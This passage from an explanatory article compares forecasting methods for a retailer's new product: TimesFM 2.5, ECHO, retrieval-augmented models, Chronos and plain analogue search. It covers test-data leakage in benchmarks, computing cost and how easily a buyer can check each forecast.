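A foundation model's benchmark scores can also be too high if its training data included the test series. Ning and colleagues left out TimesFM's results on weather and electricity because it had trained on those datasets. ECHO's tests with a later version, TimesFM 2.5, include both datasets. If that version had also trained on them, its accuracy would be overstated, and ECHO's improvement might be understated because fewer errors remained to correct. Even if the training data did not include the test series, the indirect leakage that Meyer and colleagues describe remains possible.

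A retailer can largely avoid this problem by testing on sales it made after the model's release. It could use older products in place of the kettle, as in the tuning of L and k, and compare four forecasts for the following winter: exponential smoothing, a plain analogue search, a foundation model alone, and the same foundation model with related products. This test would be much closer to the kettle's situation than another test on transformer temperatures.

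### Cost, data and traceability

Computing time is unlikely to determine which method a small retailer chooses. On one powerful graphics processor, TimesFM 2.5 took 26 milliseconds per forecast, and ECHO added about 6 milliseconds. At that rate, 300 forecasts take about ten seconds and a million take nearly nine hours, although processing them in batches would be faster. Each update of ECHO's error correction took roughly another half second. Ning and colleagues trained their added layers in about an hour, but those layers require a foundation model already trained on a very large collection of series. Copying from the target's past needs no training and used about a millionth as much computation as Chronos.

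A plain cross-series search needs no training either, and the buyer can add a new product's history as soon as it is long enough to supply a segment. A global model learns from new data only when it is retrained. However, the search needs the original histories for every forecast, while a pretrained model can forecast the kettle for a retailer with no other records.

The search is also much easier to check than a global model. If the forecast is a plain average of the continuations of 20 products, the buyer can list them, notice that three were out of stock last December, remove them and recalculate. A global model's parameters are fitted to all the products together, so removing the influence of those three requires retraining.

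Retrieval-augmented models fall in between. Ning and colleagues' method shows which segments it found and their weights, but the forecast then passes through further layers, so the buyer can't reproduce it from the segments and weights alone. ECHO's analogue correction is easier to follow because it consists of the original forecast, the analogues' average and the strength of the adjustment. TimeFKA lacks most of this benefit because the patterns it looks up are blends learned from many series and don't correspond to any particular one.

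Even a plain search is less transparent in practice if it works best with many analogues, because no buyer will inspect 500 product histories before placing an order. The buyer could still look at the ten closest analogues and at any whose continuations are far from the rest, which would catch some stock-outs, promotions and products that don't belong in the library.
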